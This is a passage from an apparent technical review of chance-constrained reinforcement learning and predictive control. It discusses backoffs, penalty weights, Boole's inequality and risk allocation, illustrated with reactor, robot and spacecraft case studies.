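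Mowbray and colleagues recommend a large κ, and a theorem supports this advice for some optimisation problems. Under certain conditions, the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained problem once the penalty weight is large enough. However, the constrained problem here is the one with tightened limits, which contains no probabilities. The theorem cannot show that the backoffs are the right size or that training has found the best policy.

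Without backoffs, no choice of κ corresponds to a particular violation budget, because the penalty depends on the average size of the overshoot, while the chance constraint limits only how often one occurs. Suppose that policy A earns a reward of 1.00 and never exceeds the biomass limit, while policy B earns 1.02 but exceeds it by 0.01 grams per litre, at one step, in a tenth of its batches. The average penalty on B is 0.001κ, so B scores higher than A in training if κ is below 20. If B's overshoots were only 0.001 grams per litre, B would score higher for any κ below 200, even though it would still break the limit in a tenth of its batches.

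The units also matter, because a nitrate overshoot of 10 milligrams per litre counts as only 0.01 when measured in grams per litre. A designer who applies one κ to all the limits therefore has to put them on comparable scales first. A very large κ makes training erratic, because the few simulated batches with an overshoot then dominate the updates to the network.

With a backoff, it matters less if the policy slightly exceeds the tightened limit. If the penalty starts at 2.515, a policy that exceeds this by 0.01 in a tenth of its batches still stays within the real limit of 2.6. The weight κ then only needs to be large enough to keep the policy close to the tightened limits most of the time, and the designer controls the violation probability by moving those limits.

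The derivation of the backoffs requires only the mean state to stay within the tightened limit, but this penalty applies to every simulated state. A policy that avoids the penalty keeps even its unlucky batches within the tightened limit, so it in effect allows for the random variation twice. This is another reason to treat a calculated backoff as a first guess.

In process control, *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) combines a predictive planner with a learned estimate of the costs beyond the planning horizon. In one variant, the upper limit of 2.4 moles per litre on a product concentration is soft, and both the planner and the cost used for learning include a penalty proportional to the overshoot. According to the appendix, such penalties on nominal predictions, which leave out disturbances, do not guarantee that the disturbed plant stays within its limits.

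### Chance Constrained Policy Optimization

If neither the backoff formula nor the penalty weight determines the violation probability, the remaining option is to measure it and correct the backoffs. Chance Constrained Policy Optimization, the method of Petsagkourakis and colleagues, does this in six steps.

1. Train a policy on the penalised reward with all backoffs at zero.
2. Simulate many runs under this policy. For every limit and every step, compute an initial backoff from the empirical quantile, as described above.
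3. Multiply the initial backoffs by one adjustable number per limit.
4. Train the policy again with the tightened limits.
5. Simulate many runs under the new policy and count the fraction that respect every limit at every step.
6. Compare this fraction with the required probability 1 − α, choose new multipliers, and return to step 3 until the two agree closely enough.

The initial backoffs need to be adjusted after retraining because they describe the spread of batches under the first policy. Once the limits tighten, the retrained policy feeds the reactor differently, which changes the spread. The spread may narrow, for example if the new policy corrects deviations earlier, and the original backoffs are then too large.

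With one multiplier for each limit, three limits at six steps require a search for three numbers instead of eighteen backoffs. Each multiplier scales all the backoffs for its limit by the same factor, so a step where the simulated batches differ widely keeps a larger backoff than a step where they are close together.

Testing each set of multipliers requires a full round of training, so a search with hundreds of trials would be impractical. Petsagkourakis and colleagues therefore use Bayesian optimisation, a method for functions that are slow to evaluate. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and places the next trial where the predicted outcome is promising or the uncertainty is large.

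The fraction in step 5 estimates P(X ≤ 0), where X is the largest of all the values gⱼ(xₜ) in a run, so it measures the joint constraint directly. A Clopper–Pearson bound can replace the raw fraction to account for the limited number of test runs. The quantile level in step 2 is a tuning parameter and does not have to be a share of α, because the method does not rely on the individual violation probabilities adding up to the budget. The method tightens the limits one by one, but its assurance comes entirely from the test in step 5, not from Boole's inequality, and holds only for the simulator used in that test.

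Petsagkourakis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated bioreactor in two case studies. In the first, the required probability of respecting all limits was 0.99. The policy trained without backoffs achieved only 0.51. With backoffs, the measured probability was 1.00, slightly higher than required, and the final product concentration fell by about 2 per cent, from 0.167 to 0.163. A measured probability of 1.00 is also of little use in the search for the right backoffs, since larger backoffs would produce the same figure with less product.

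The second case study used a model learned from data and required the policy to satisfy the joint constraint with a probability of 0.95. The policy satisfied it in 24 per cent of runs without backoffs and in 97 per cent with them. The backoffs reduced the final product by more than in the first case study, from 0.171 to 0.153, or more than 10 per cent. The learned model's own uncertainty, added to the variation in the process, may explain part of the larger loss.

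Petsagkourakis and colleagues do not state whether the 1,000 simulated runs behind the 97 per cent figure used the learned model or the original equations. Either way, the result shows that the tuning worked, but it is evidence that the policy can cope with a process that differs from its training model only if the runs used the original equations. The earlier work on predictive control, the source of the bioreactor example, did apply its controllers to the equations that stood in for the real plant.

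### Q-learning with a forecast of the worst violation

Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, apply backoffs to a different family of algorithms. In Q-learning, a network Q(x, u) estimates the total future reward after action u in state x, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. Pan and colleagues add a second kind of network, one for each limit, which they call an "oracle". It estimates the worst value that gⱼ will reach at any time from the present step to the end of the run:

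ĝⱼₜ = max gⱼ(xₛ), taken over all steps s ≥ t.

The training data for this network are easy to collect, since after each simulated run the computer can look up the worst value that followed every step. The forecast matters because an action may cause a violation long afterwards. Pan and colleagues compare this to a car accelerating towards a wall, which can already be going too fast to stop in time although it has not yet hit anything.

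At each step, the policy solves a small optimisation problem. It maximises Q(x, u) over the possible actions, subject to

Gⱼ(x, u) + bⱼ ≤ 0 for every limit j,

where Gⱼ is the oracle network and bⱼ its backoff. The problem is nonconvex, so Pan and colleagues use an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many candidate actions, keeps the best and varies them. Candidates that overstep the tightened limit receive a large penalty. Finding an action took 0.03 seconds on average in their second case study, against 0.4 seconds for a predictive controller.

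During training, the backoffs start out negative and shrink towards zero, which loosens the limits at first so that the policy can explore widely before the real limits apply. For a nitrate limit of 800 milligrams per litre, the initial backoff was −500, so at first the policy could choose any action with a nitrate forecast of up to 1,300. Training took 2,000 rounds of 100 simulated batches each.

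After training, the backoffs tighten the limits in the usual way. Pan and colleagues simulate 1,000 runs, count how many respect a limit, and adjust its backoff until the fraction matches the target. They use Broyden's method, which solves a set of equations from successive trial values without derivatives. The networks stay fixed while the backoffs change, so each trial requires only a round of simulation, whereas Chance Constrained Policy Optimization has to train a new policy. However, the networks learned their forecasts from runs under looser limits, so they may be less accurate for the more cautious policy.

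The first case study is a simulated culture of the cyanobacterium *Arthrospira platensis*, which produces the pigment phycocyanin. Nitrate must stay below 800 milligrams per litre, and the ratio of product to biomass may not exceed 11 milligrams per gram. The second case study is a chemical reactor that turns a raw material into a product in two stages. Its temperature must stay below 420 kelvin for safety, and the volume of its contents below 800 litres. Pan and colleagues set the permitted violation probability at 1 per cent for the culture and 10 per cent for the reactor, which they considered the harder problem.

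| Case study | Runs that break a limit, without backoffs | With backoffs | Permitted | Change in product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, first | 49% | 0% | 1% | −2% |
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, second | 76% | 3% | 5% | −11% |
| Pan and colleagues, phycocyanin | 82% | 1% | 1% | −2% |
| Pan and colleagues, two-stage reactor | 44% | 9% | 10% | −22% |

The high violation rates without backoffs may arise because a network trained on past runs predicts something close to the typical worst value for a given state and action. Even when the policy keeps this typical value within the limit, many runs can still exceed the limit.

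The backoffs reduce the amount of product by anywhere from about 2 per cent to 22 per cent. In the 22 per cent case, the amount fell from 680 to 532, but part of the original 680 came from runs that overheated the reactor, so not all of the loss is due to excess caution.

Although Pan and colleagues present the method as a way to satisfy joint chance constraints, they tuned the backoffs for one limit at a time. In *Constrained Q-Learning for Batch Process Optimization*, a shorter account of the phycocyanin study, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues say they did this for simplicity. They allowed each limit the full violation probability, 1 per cent for the culture and 10 per cent for the reactor, where an equal split under Boole's inequality would have allowed half. With two limits, the tuning alone therefore guarantees only that at most 2 per cent of culture runs and 20 per cent of reactor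 runs break a limit.

The measured joint violation rates still met the targets because only one limit was broken in each case. With backoffs, none of the 400 test runs for the culture broke the nitrate limit, and all the violations were of the ratio limit. In the reactor, all the violations were of the temperature limit. If each limit had been broken as often as allowed, and in different runs, the same procedure would have given a joint violation rate of twice the target.

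Pan and colleagues also compare their policies with a predictive controller, which broke a limit in 53 per cent of runs for the culture and 66 per cent for the reactor. This comparison gives the learned policy an advantage because the controller planned with the average values of the uncertain parameters and had no backoffs, so it resembled the untuned policy more than the tuned one. A predictive controller with backoffs, like the one in the 2019 study, would have been a stronger baseline.

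### Work since 2025

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes both methods as part of a trend towards building predictions of violations and measures of uncertainty into the learning algorithm. It states that Chance Constrained Policy Optimization guarantees that joint chance constraints are met "with high probability". This is fair if the guarantee applies only to the simulator in which the final policy was tested.

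The survey also mentions tools from control theory that restrict the actions themselves, such as control barrier functions, which set a condition on each action that keeps the state from leaving a safe region. Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control*, also list barrier functions and constrained Markov decision processes as ways to include safety constraints. Barrier functions are attractive because they protect at every step of a run, whereas a penalty only makes violations less rewarding on average. But Pan and colleagues had already objected that barrier functions need a model of the process and a way to handle its randomness, which is much of what an engineer hopes to avoid by using reinforcement learning.

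*Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) returns to predictive control. It starts from the data of a simple existing controller and improves its Gaussian process model after each simulated batch. In the case study with an economic objective, the planner committed significant violations when it constrained only the mean of the predicted states. With a 95 per cent chance constraint, it kept to conditions for which it had plenty of data. This has a similar effect to a backoff proportional to the model's uncertainty.

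*Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a method closely related to Chance Constrained Policy Optimization to trajectory planning. This method also trains a policy with penalties, but calculates them from a group of simulated runs. For a constraint with a permitted violation probability of 5 per cent, the algorithm takes the 95th percentile of the overshoot across the runs and penalises the policy only if this percentile is above zero. The penalty is therefore zero once no more than about 5 per cent of the runs break the constraint, however large their violations are.

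This removes the mismatch between the size of overshoots and their frequency without backoffs. The weight still matters while the percentile is above zero, because the policy can accept a higher violation rate to use less fuel. The paper acknowledges that the method's flexibility shifts some of the design work to choosing metrics, penalty weights and scaling. Each constraint has its own permitted violation probability, so a designer with a joint limit has to divide that limit among the constraints or test the joint probability separately.

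## How much caution does the split add beyond what was asked?

Excess caution, such as Priore and Oishi found with their docking satellite, makes a satellite burn more fuel and a reactor make less product. It can come from Boole's inequality, from the tail inequality that sets each backoff, or from a penalty that accounts for the same random variation twice.

### Where the extra caution comes from

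Suppose the operator of the lutein reactor sets α = 0.05 and divides it equally among the eighteen checks, so each gets about 0.0028. Suppose also that biomass is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.025 grams per litre. The table shows how far the mean biomass must then stay below the limit of 2.6.

| Calculation | Distance in standard deviations | Highest permitted mean |
|---|---|---|
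| No split, all violations in the same batches | 1.6 | 2.56 |
| Boole's inequality with the normal quantile | 2.8 | 2.53 |
| Boole's inequality with Vysochanskij–Petunin | 12.6 | 2.28 |
| Boole's inequality with Cantelli | 18.9 | 2.13 |

The top row shows the case in which a batch that fails one check fails all of them, so each check can use the full 5 per cent. This case is the most favourable for the policy, so Boole's inequality adds at most 1.1 standard deviations of margin here, or 0.03 grams per litre. Cantelli's inequality adds another 16 standard deviations, so if the data are close to normal, it adds far more unnecessary caution than the split does.

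Penalising every simulated state adds an amount of caution that no formula gives, because it depends on the penalty weight and on how training goes. Suppose the engineer uses the normal quantile, and training keeps 95 per cent of the individual biomass values, not just their mean, below the tightened limit of 2.53. The mean then lies 4.4 standard deviations below the real limit. The check fails in about five of every million batches, although its share of the joint violation probability would allow 2,800.

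Simulation can separate these losses. If each check fails much less often than its share allows, the tail inequality or the penalty is responsible. If the checks use up their shares but few batches fail, the cause is Boole's inequality. The satellite had 32 checks, so if they had used up the budget of 0.15, at least one check would have had a failure probability of 0.15/32 or more, which is about 470 expected failures in 100,000 runs. There were none, so Boole's inequality cannot be the whole explanation.

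### Dependence decides how much Boole's inequality loses

Even if every check in the reactor fails exactly as often as its share of 0.0028 allows, the joint violation probability depends on how the failures overlap.

| How the failures overlap | Joint violation probability | Part of the budget used |
|---|---|---|
| No two in the same batch | 0.05 | 100% |
| Independent | 0.0488 | 98% |
| Always together | 0.0028 | 6% |

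A short identity covers the cases in between. Let N be the number of failed checks in a batch. The sum in Boole's inequality is the average of N over all batches, and batches without a failure contribute nothing to it, so

P(N ≥ 1) = (sum of the individual probabilities) / (average of N among batches with a failure).

Boole's inequality therefore overstates the joint probability by a factor equal to the average number of checks that a failing batch fails. If that number is six, a budget of 5 per cent yields a true violation probability of 0.8 per cent. For the lutein reactor, the factor cannot exceed eighteen.

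Priore and Oishi, and Priore, Bidram and Oishi (2022) in *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems with Time Varying Random Plant Parameters*, incorrectly state that Boole's inequality holds with equality only when the constraints are independent. Equality requires that no two violations ever happen together, as when a temperature cannot be above its upper limit and below its lower limit at the same moment. Two independent violations with probability 0.1 each coincide with probability 0.01, so their probabilities sum to 0.20, while the probability of at least one violation is 0.19. The mistake does not affect the safety of either method, because both need only the inequality. But it could lead readers to use the independence formula as a remedy, which would recover almost none of the lost budget.

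Violations at successive steps tend to occur together because the state carries over. How strongly they depend on each other is determined by where the randomness enters. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi, 2023) illustrates this with robots. When rocks are falling, each moment brings a new risk, so independence is a fair assumption. When the obstacle is a pillar in a fixed but uncertain position, that one unknown decides the whole run. The collision probability is then the probability that the pillar stands in the area the robot sweeps, however many times we check for a collision. A culture whose growth rate varies between batches but not within a batch is more like the pillar.

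### Finer time steps make the sum grow

Suppose that 1 per cent of batches exceed the biomass limit, each for the whole final hour. Boole's sum counts a batch once for every check it fails, so checking more often raises the sum even though the share of bad batches stays at 1 per cent. The sum is about 0.01 with hourly checks, 0.6 with a check every minute, and 1.2 with a check every half minute, which is impossible for a probability.

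Coarse steps have the opposite fault, because they miss violations between checks. Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, shows both effects. Let it start at zero, and set the limit so that the path ends above it with probability 0.025. The probability that the path crosses the limit at any time is exactly twice as large, 0.05. This is the reflection principle: after first touching the limit, the path is equally likely to end above or below it, so a single check at the end catches half of the crossings. For equally spaced checks, the sum comes to:

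| Number of checks | Boole's sum | True probability of crossing at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.052 | 0.05 |
| 60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 600 | 3.9 | 0.05 |

Six checks give nearly the right answer, but only because the two errors happen to cancel.

Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, prove that the sum of the collision probabilities at the checkpoints along a fixed path grows without limit as checkpoints are added. Normal noise could put the robot anywhere, so its collision probability at each checkpoint is at least some positive number ε, and the sum over k checkpoints is at least kε. The formula for independent collisions tends to 1 as k grows. With enough checkpoints, either calculation rejects every path, including acceptably safe ones.

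### Measurements on simulated robots

Robot planners often check a path at a hundred points or more, so this effect is larger for them than for a six-step reactor. Janson and colleagues tested the effect on robots that follow a planned path under feedback control, with normally distributed noise in both movement and sensing. Their planner enlarges the obstacles, finds an efficient path around them and estimates the collision probability by simulating the robot. It then adjusts the enlargement until the estimate meets the 1 per cent target. They averaged the results over 400 runs of the planner.

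For a robot moving in a plane, with about 100 checkpoints, the simulated collision probability was 1.01 per cent and Boole's sum was 22.67 per cent. By the identity above, this would mean that a colliding run is inside an obstacle at about 22 checkpoints on average, although approximations in the probability at each checkpoint may explain part of the gap. Treating collisions at different checkpoints as independent gave 20.35 per cent. Conditioning each collision probability on safety at the previous checkpoint gave 2.04 per cent, so most of the error came from ignoring dependence between checkpoints.

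Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, simulated a car steering around randomly placed obstacles for 2.5 seconds, with 60 control updates a second. They planned 100 paths that had only to avoid the obstacles in the absence of noise, and 50 that also had to keep the estimated collision probability below 10 per cent. For each path, they compared several estimates of the collision probability with the collision rate in 1,000 simulated runs.

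*Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (Patil and Tanaka, 2022) used 100 random environments and 100,000 simulated runs per path. The robot had no feedback to correct its drift, so its position became more uncertain as it travelled.

| Study and case | Simulated collision probability | Boole's sum |
|---|---|---|
| Janson and colleagues, robot in a plane | 1.0% | 23% |
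| Janson and colleagues, robot in three dimensions with momentum | 0.7% | 12% |
| Frey and colleagues, paths with limited risk | 3.2% | 52% |
| Frey and colleagues, other paths | 26% | 324% |
| Patil and Tanaka, finest time steps | 27% | 325% |

In the rows with low collision probabilities, which are the most relevant to a chance constraint, the sum was still 16 to 22 times too large.

Patil and Tanaka also varied the time step. On average, the sum was too low by 0.14 at their coarsest setting and too high by 2.98 at the finest. At one setting in between, the average error was almost zero (−0.002), but the sum was still too low for about 40 per cent of the paths, so a designer cannot fix the problem by choosing a good time step.

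### Counting only new violations

Boole's inequality becomes exact if each failing run counts only once, at its first violation, because a run cannot have two first violations. But the probability of a first violation at step five, for example, is hard to compute because it depends on what happened at steps one to four. Frey and colleagues therefore use a simpler count. For each interval, they add the probability that the robot is safe at the start and enters an obstacle before the end. A run that enters an obstacle counts once, and counts again only if it leaves and re-enters.

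On the paths with limited risk, this reduced the average error from +0.485 to +0.006 but made the estimate less reliable. For 86 per cent of these paths, the estimate was no more than 5 per cent below the simulated value, compared with 100 per cent for Boole's sum.

In discrete time, the same idea gives a strict bound, which is a special case of Hunter's inequality:

P(at least one violation) ≤ Σ P(Vₜ) − Σ P(Vₜ₋₁ and Vₜ),

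where Vₜ is a violation at step t. If biomass breaks its limit at all six steps or at none, with probability p, the right-hand side is 6p − 5p = p, which is exact. If no two violations ever coincide, the second sum is zero and the bound is exact again.

Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, compared this bound with Boole's for a robot with feedback control, again on 100 random paths. Boole's bound, capped at 1, differed from the simulated probability by 41 percentage points on average, and the bound with consecutive pairs differed by 10. The bound with consecutive pairs took 0.18 seconds to compute, compared with 0.01 seconds for Boole's and 47 seconds for simulation. Hunter's bound also loses accuracy as the time steps shrink, but more slowly than Boole's.

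These corrections suit planners that can compute the probability of two violations occurring together from a formula. For a neural network policy on a nonlinear reactor, an engineer would usually have to estimate that probability by simulation, and could already count how many of the same simulated batches break at least one limit.

### Other approximations under normal noise

A joint constraint can also be made computable without Boole's inequality, which adds up the violation probabilities of the individual limits. In *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises*, Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard (2019) instead rewrite the correlated noise as independent components and assign each an interval. The probability that all components stay in their intervals is then an exact product. This method adds its own caution because the controller must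 respect the limits for every combination of values within the intervals.

One of their tests has two masses joined by a spring and a damper. A force on one mass must bring both close to a boundary that neither may cross at any of 20 steps. They planned the forces in advance with each method and simulated 10,000 runs.

| Required probability | Method | Measured probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
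| 0.6 | Boole's inequality | 0.958 | 729.7 |
| 0.6 | Independent components | 0.774 | 597.7 |
| 0.8 | Boole's inequality | 0.978 | 788.4 |
| 0.8 | Independent components | 0.911 | 695.9 |

With Boole's inequality, the controller used only about a tenth of the violation budget in both cases. The inequality itself caused this, because the noise was normal, the individual probabilities were exact, and the optimiser could choose the shares. The alternative used about half the budget and cut the cost by 18 and 12 per cent, but it is slower and generally not convex, whereas the Boole version is convex under some further conditions. The alternative also requires that the control actions leave the spread of the noise unchanged, which is not true of a feedback policy on a nonlinear reactor.

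An older approach constructs a confidence ellipsoid, a region that contains the whole random vector with the required probability, and keeps the entire ellipsoid within the limits. Li and colleagues left this approach out of their comparison because earlier work had shown it to be generally more cautious than Boole's inequality. Paiola and colleagues also call such approximations very conservative. They are conservative because the ellipsoid excludes large deviations in every direction, including harmless ones such as unusually low biomass. For normal noise in three concentrations at six steps, a 95 per cent ellipsoid extends 5.4 standard deviations towards each limit, almost twice the 2.8 that Boole's inequality requires.

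### When no policy is left

Excess caution often reduces performance less than one would expect from the probabilities alone. Janson and colleagues note that the tails of a normal distribution fall off so fast that reducing a violation probability from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent requires only about 20 per cent more distance from the mean. In a second docking test by Priore and Oishi, where the required success rate was 85 per cent, the split version succeeded in 99.96 per cent of runs and a sampling method without a split in 98.93 per cent. The extra caution raised the fuel-based objective, which the controller tries to minimise, by only about 6 per cent. With heavier tails, the same reduction in risk would require a larger increase in distance from the mean.

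Performance can also worsen abruptly. Once the safety distance is wider than a gap between two obstacles, the robot has to take another route, and if every gap is too narrow, the planner finds no path.

Splitting the violation budget can leave a problem with no solution even when the joint constraint is easy to meet. Suppose a reactor's temperature must stay within a band 10 kelvin wide at nine steps, which gives eighteen individual constraints, and at most 5 per cent of batches may leave the band. The temperature varies between batches with a standard deviation of 2 kelvin that no policy can reduce, and each batch keeps the same deviation at every step. With the mean in the middle of the band, 1.2 per cent of batches leave it, well within the budget. Under Boole's inequality, those same batches are counted at all nine steps, which gives a bound of 11 per cent. Moving the mean raises this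 bound, and an unequal division doesn't help because the shares would still have to add up to at least 11 per cent.

If no policy can satisfy the constraints, an optimisation solver would report that no solution exists. Training with a penalty gives no such warning, because it always returns some policy. The engineer sees only that the penalties never disappear, and could easily mistake this for a failure of training.

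### Does the surplus protect against a wrong model?

One argument for keeping the extra caution is that the real process will differ from the model, and a policy that is safer than necessary in simulation has a margin for that difference. Janson and colleagues acknowledge that Boole's inequality, though overly conservative, errs "on the safe side" when it combines the individual probabilities.

The split does leave a reserve, but its size is unrelated to the model's errors. In the earlier example of eighteen checks, with α = 0.05 and a backoff of 2.8 standard deviations, each check fails with probability 2.4 per cent if every limited quantity in the real process runs 0.8 standard deviations closer to its limit than the model predicts. If the violations always occur together, the joint probability is also 2.4 per cent, which is below the 5 per cent allowed, so the reserve is enough to cover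 the error. With the same error but no two violations occurring together, the joint probability is 44 per cent.

Checking the constraints at ten times as many time steps would also raise the backoff from 2.8 to 3.5 standard deviations, even though the model would be just as accurate.

The surplus can also be smallest when the engineer needs it most, because every backoff is a multiple of the model's predicted standard deviation. If the model predicts half the real spread, the backoff is only 1.4 real standard deviations. More than 8 per cent of batches would then break a limit, even in the most favourable case, where all violations fall in the same batches. The robot studies do not test the surplus against such errors, because they simulated the same noise that they assumed in their calculations. To protect against a wrong model, an engineer has to estimate how wrong it could be and set a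 margin for that.

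## Does an unequal division of the violation probability help?

An equal split gives every check the same share of the violation budget, including checks that the policy would almost never fail. In the lutein reactor, for example, biomass is probably far below its limit early in the batch and much closer to it at harvest, so most of the first step's share would be wasted. An unequal split can move that probability to a check where a smaller backoff would let the reactor produce more.

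*An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) introduced this idea under the name risk allocation and tested it on an underwater vehicle that plans its own depth. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, by Ono and colleagues, explains it with a racing car whose probability of hitting a wall must not exceed 0.1 per cent. Driving close to the wall shortens the path at a corner but saves no time on a straight, so a good driver takes most of the permitted risk at the corners.

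### When is a division the best one?

Let αᵢ be constraint i's share of the violation probability, and let J be the lowest cost any plan can achieve with the given shares. A larger share allows a smaller backoff, which leaves more plans to choose from, so J never increases when a share increases.

A constraint is active if the best plan lies exactly on its tightened limit. Suppose that an extra 0.001 of probability would reduce the cost by 5 at one active constraint and by 2 at another. Moving a little probability from the second to the first would lower the cost, so this division is not the best. At the best division, a small extra amount of probability would reduce the cost equally at every active constraint. Giving an inactive constraint a larger share would not reduce the cost, so it should keep only as much probability as the plan uses.

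Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, split the marginal gain into two factors, the cost saved per unit of backoff and the backoff saved per unit of probability. Call the first factor cᵢ. If the limited quantity is normal with standard deviation σᵢ, its backoff is σᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − αᵢ), and the second factor is σᵢ/φ(zᵢ), where φ is the standard normal density. The condition for the best division is then

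cᵢσᵢ / φ(zᵢ) = λ for every active constraint i,

with the same number λ for all of them. The density φ is tiny far out in the tail, so an active constraint with a very small share gains a great deal from slightly more probability.

Suppose two active constraints have standard deviations of 1 and 3, each unit of backoff has a cost of 1 for either constraint, and the violation budget is 0.05. Under an equal split, each constraint has a share of 0.025 and a quantile of 1.96, so the cost is 1.96 + 3 × 1.96 = 7.84. An extra 0.001 of probability would lower the cost by about 0.017 at the first constraint and 0.051 at the second, so moving probability from the first to the second lowers the total. The two reductions are equal, at about 0.035, when the shares are 0.0107 and 0.0393. The quantiles are then 2.30 and 1.76, which lowers the cost to 2.30 + 3 × 1.76 = 7.58.

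This saves only 3 per cent, although the second constraint now has almost four times the share of the first. The choice of split matters much more when some constraints are inactive. If we add sixteen constraints that the plan never comes near, for a total of eighteen as in the reactor, an equal split gives the two active constraints only 0.0028 each, while the best split still gives them almost the whole budget.

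| Backoff formula | Inactive constraints | Cost, equal split | Cost, best split | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal quantile | 0 | 7.84 | 7.58 | 3% |
| Normal quantile | 16 | 11.09 | 7.58 | 32% |
| Cantelli | 0 | 25.0 | 23.8 | 5% |
| Cantelli | 16 | 75.8 | 23.8 | 69% |

The saving is largest with Cantelli's inequality, because its backoff grows quickly as the share shrinks. *Stochastic model predictive control with joint chance constraints* combines this inequality with optimised shares in a predictive controller and demonstrates the method on a fermentation that produces acetone, butanol and ethanol.

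### Iterative risk allocation

Marginal gains can be awkward to compute because they require the sensitivity of the best plan to every backoff. Ono and Williams developed an algorithm for linear systems with normally distributed noise that avoids this computation and only checks which constraints are active.

1. Give every constraint an equal share of the budget.
2. Find the best plan under the backoffs that these shares require.
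3. Stop if all the constraints are active, or if none of them is.
4. For each inactive constraint, calculate the probability that the plan really breaks it, and move its share part of the way down to that value.
5. Divide the freed probability equally among the active constraints.
6. Return to step 2, and stop once the cost hardly changes from one round to the next.

(The printed algorithm has the last test the wrong way round. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, give it correctly.)

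The cost cannot rise from one round to the next. Step 4 tightens only limits that the current plan does not reach, so that plan is still allowed and still the best. Step 5 then loosens the limits that the plan does reach, which may lower the cost but cannot raise it.

However, the algorithm stops when all the constraints are active, even if their marginal gains differ. In the two-constraint example, both are active from the start, so it would stop in the first round at a cost of 7.84 and never reach 7.58. With the sixteen inactive constraints added, it would lower the cost from 11.09 to about 7.84, which is more than nine tenths of the possible reduction. All of that reduction would come from reassigning unneeded probability from the inactive constraints.

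Ono and Williams tested the algorithm on 237 random problems in which a position had to stay between two bounds for ten steps, with an allowed violation probability of 0.05. It reached an average objective value of 0.0906 (lower is better) in 0.33 seconds. A subgradient method, which unlike the algorithm uses marginal gains, reached 0.0957 at best after 300 rounds and about half a minute. The older ellipsoid method reached 0.3502. The comparison shows that the algorithm is fast, but it leaves out Boole's inequality with equal shares, so it does not show how much the unequal shares contributed. In simulation, the plans failed with an average probability of 0.0378, about three quarters of what was allowed.

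### Choosing the shares and the actions together

In some problems, a standard solver can find the best shares and the best plan at once. Blackmore and Ono showed this in 2009, and Ono and colleagues use the result in their planner. For normal noise, each individual constraint becomes

mean of gᵢ + σᵢΦ⁻¹(1 − αᵢ) ≤ 0.

If the system is linear, the mean is a linear function of the planned actions. The second term is convex in the share αᵢ as long as αᵢ is at most one half. The constraint is therefore convex in the actions and shares together, so a solver can find the best combination, which gives 7.58 rather than 7.84 in the earlier example.

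This requires a convex cost, limits that enclose a convex region, a violation budget of at most 0.5, and a spread σᵢ that the planned actions do not affect. Nemirovski and Shapiro had warned that optimising the shares destroys convexity, because in their more general problem the decision can change the spread as well as the mean.

Ono and colleagues extend the method to two cases that break these conditions. The space around an obstacle is not convex, so their planner searches over the sides it could pass on and solves a convex problem for each candidate. A thruster at full power can no longer correct errors as planned, so the position is no longer normally distributed. They therefore reserve part of the allowed violation probability for the case where a thruster reaches its limit.

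Neither extension covers a neural network policy on a nonlinear reactor. The reactor's concentrations are generally not normally distributed, and changing the policy changes their spread.

### Feedback changes the spread

Some predictive controllers also choose how strongly to correct deviations while the process runs. Stronger feedback narrows the spread σᵢ, so σᵢ becomes a variable and the constraint contains the product σᵢΦ⁻¹(1 − αᵢ). This product is not convex in both factors together, but the problem is convex in either factor when the other is fixed.

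Vitus and Tomlin, in *On Feedback Design and Risk Allocation in Chance Constrained Control*, therefore optimise the feedback and the shares in turn. They planned a robot's path with a violation budget of 0.15. With optimised feedback and equal shares, the cost was 0.146, and optimising the shares for that feedback reduced it to 0.116, or by 21 per cent. (They report 26 per cent, measured against the lower figure.)

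They also tried a cruder method, which kept all the shares equal but raised them together until the actual violation probabilities added up to the budget. This reduced the cost to 0.120. The comparison is imperfect because the cruder method also adjusted the feedback in each of its 16 rounds. Still, it suggests that most of the gain came from using probability that would otherwise have gone unused, and that the exact division among the active constraints mattered less.

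Pilipovsky and Tsiotras applied iterative risk allocation to a simulated spacecraft approaching another over 15 steps. The approaching craft had to stay within a region visible from the other, with a violation probability of at most 0.03.

| | Equal shares | Iterative risk allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Reported joint violation probability | 0.0123 | 0.02998 |
| Index of the spread at the final step | 0.5546 | 0.6279 |

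The spacecraft used almost the whole budget instead of two fifths of it, but the cost fell only slightly. Using up the budget is therefore a poor measure of success, since the extra risk may reduce the cost very little. The final spread was wider but stayed within the permitted maximum, and a wider spread is not an advantage in itself either.

The 0.02998 may also be the sum of the individual probabilities rather than the true joint probability. Nearly all the randomness in this simulation comes from the starting state, so a spacecraft outside the region at one step would often be outside at the next, and the joint probability should be clearly below the sum. The claim that the shares are optimal relies on Ono and Williams's convexity proof, which assumes a fixed spread, but here the feedback changes the spread.

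Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, object that alternating between feedback and shares may not converge even to a local optimum. Their controller optimises the shares while choosing among 125 precomputed feedback settings. Because the list is finite, the spread under each setting is known. In one version, they take logarithms to turn the troublesome product of the spread and the normal quantile into a sum, then replace the logarithm of the quantile with a close convex approximation.

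A simulated vehicle had to reach a target while staying inside a permitted region, with a joint violation probability of at most 0.15 over a ten-step plan. The table gives the average time to compute one plan.

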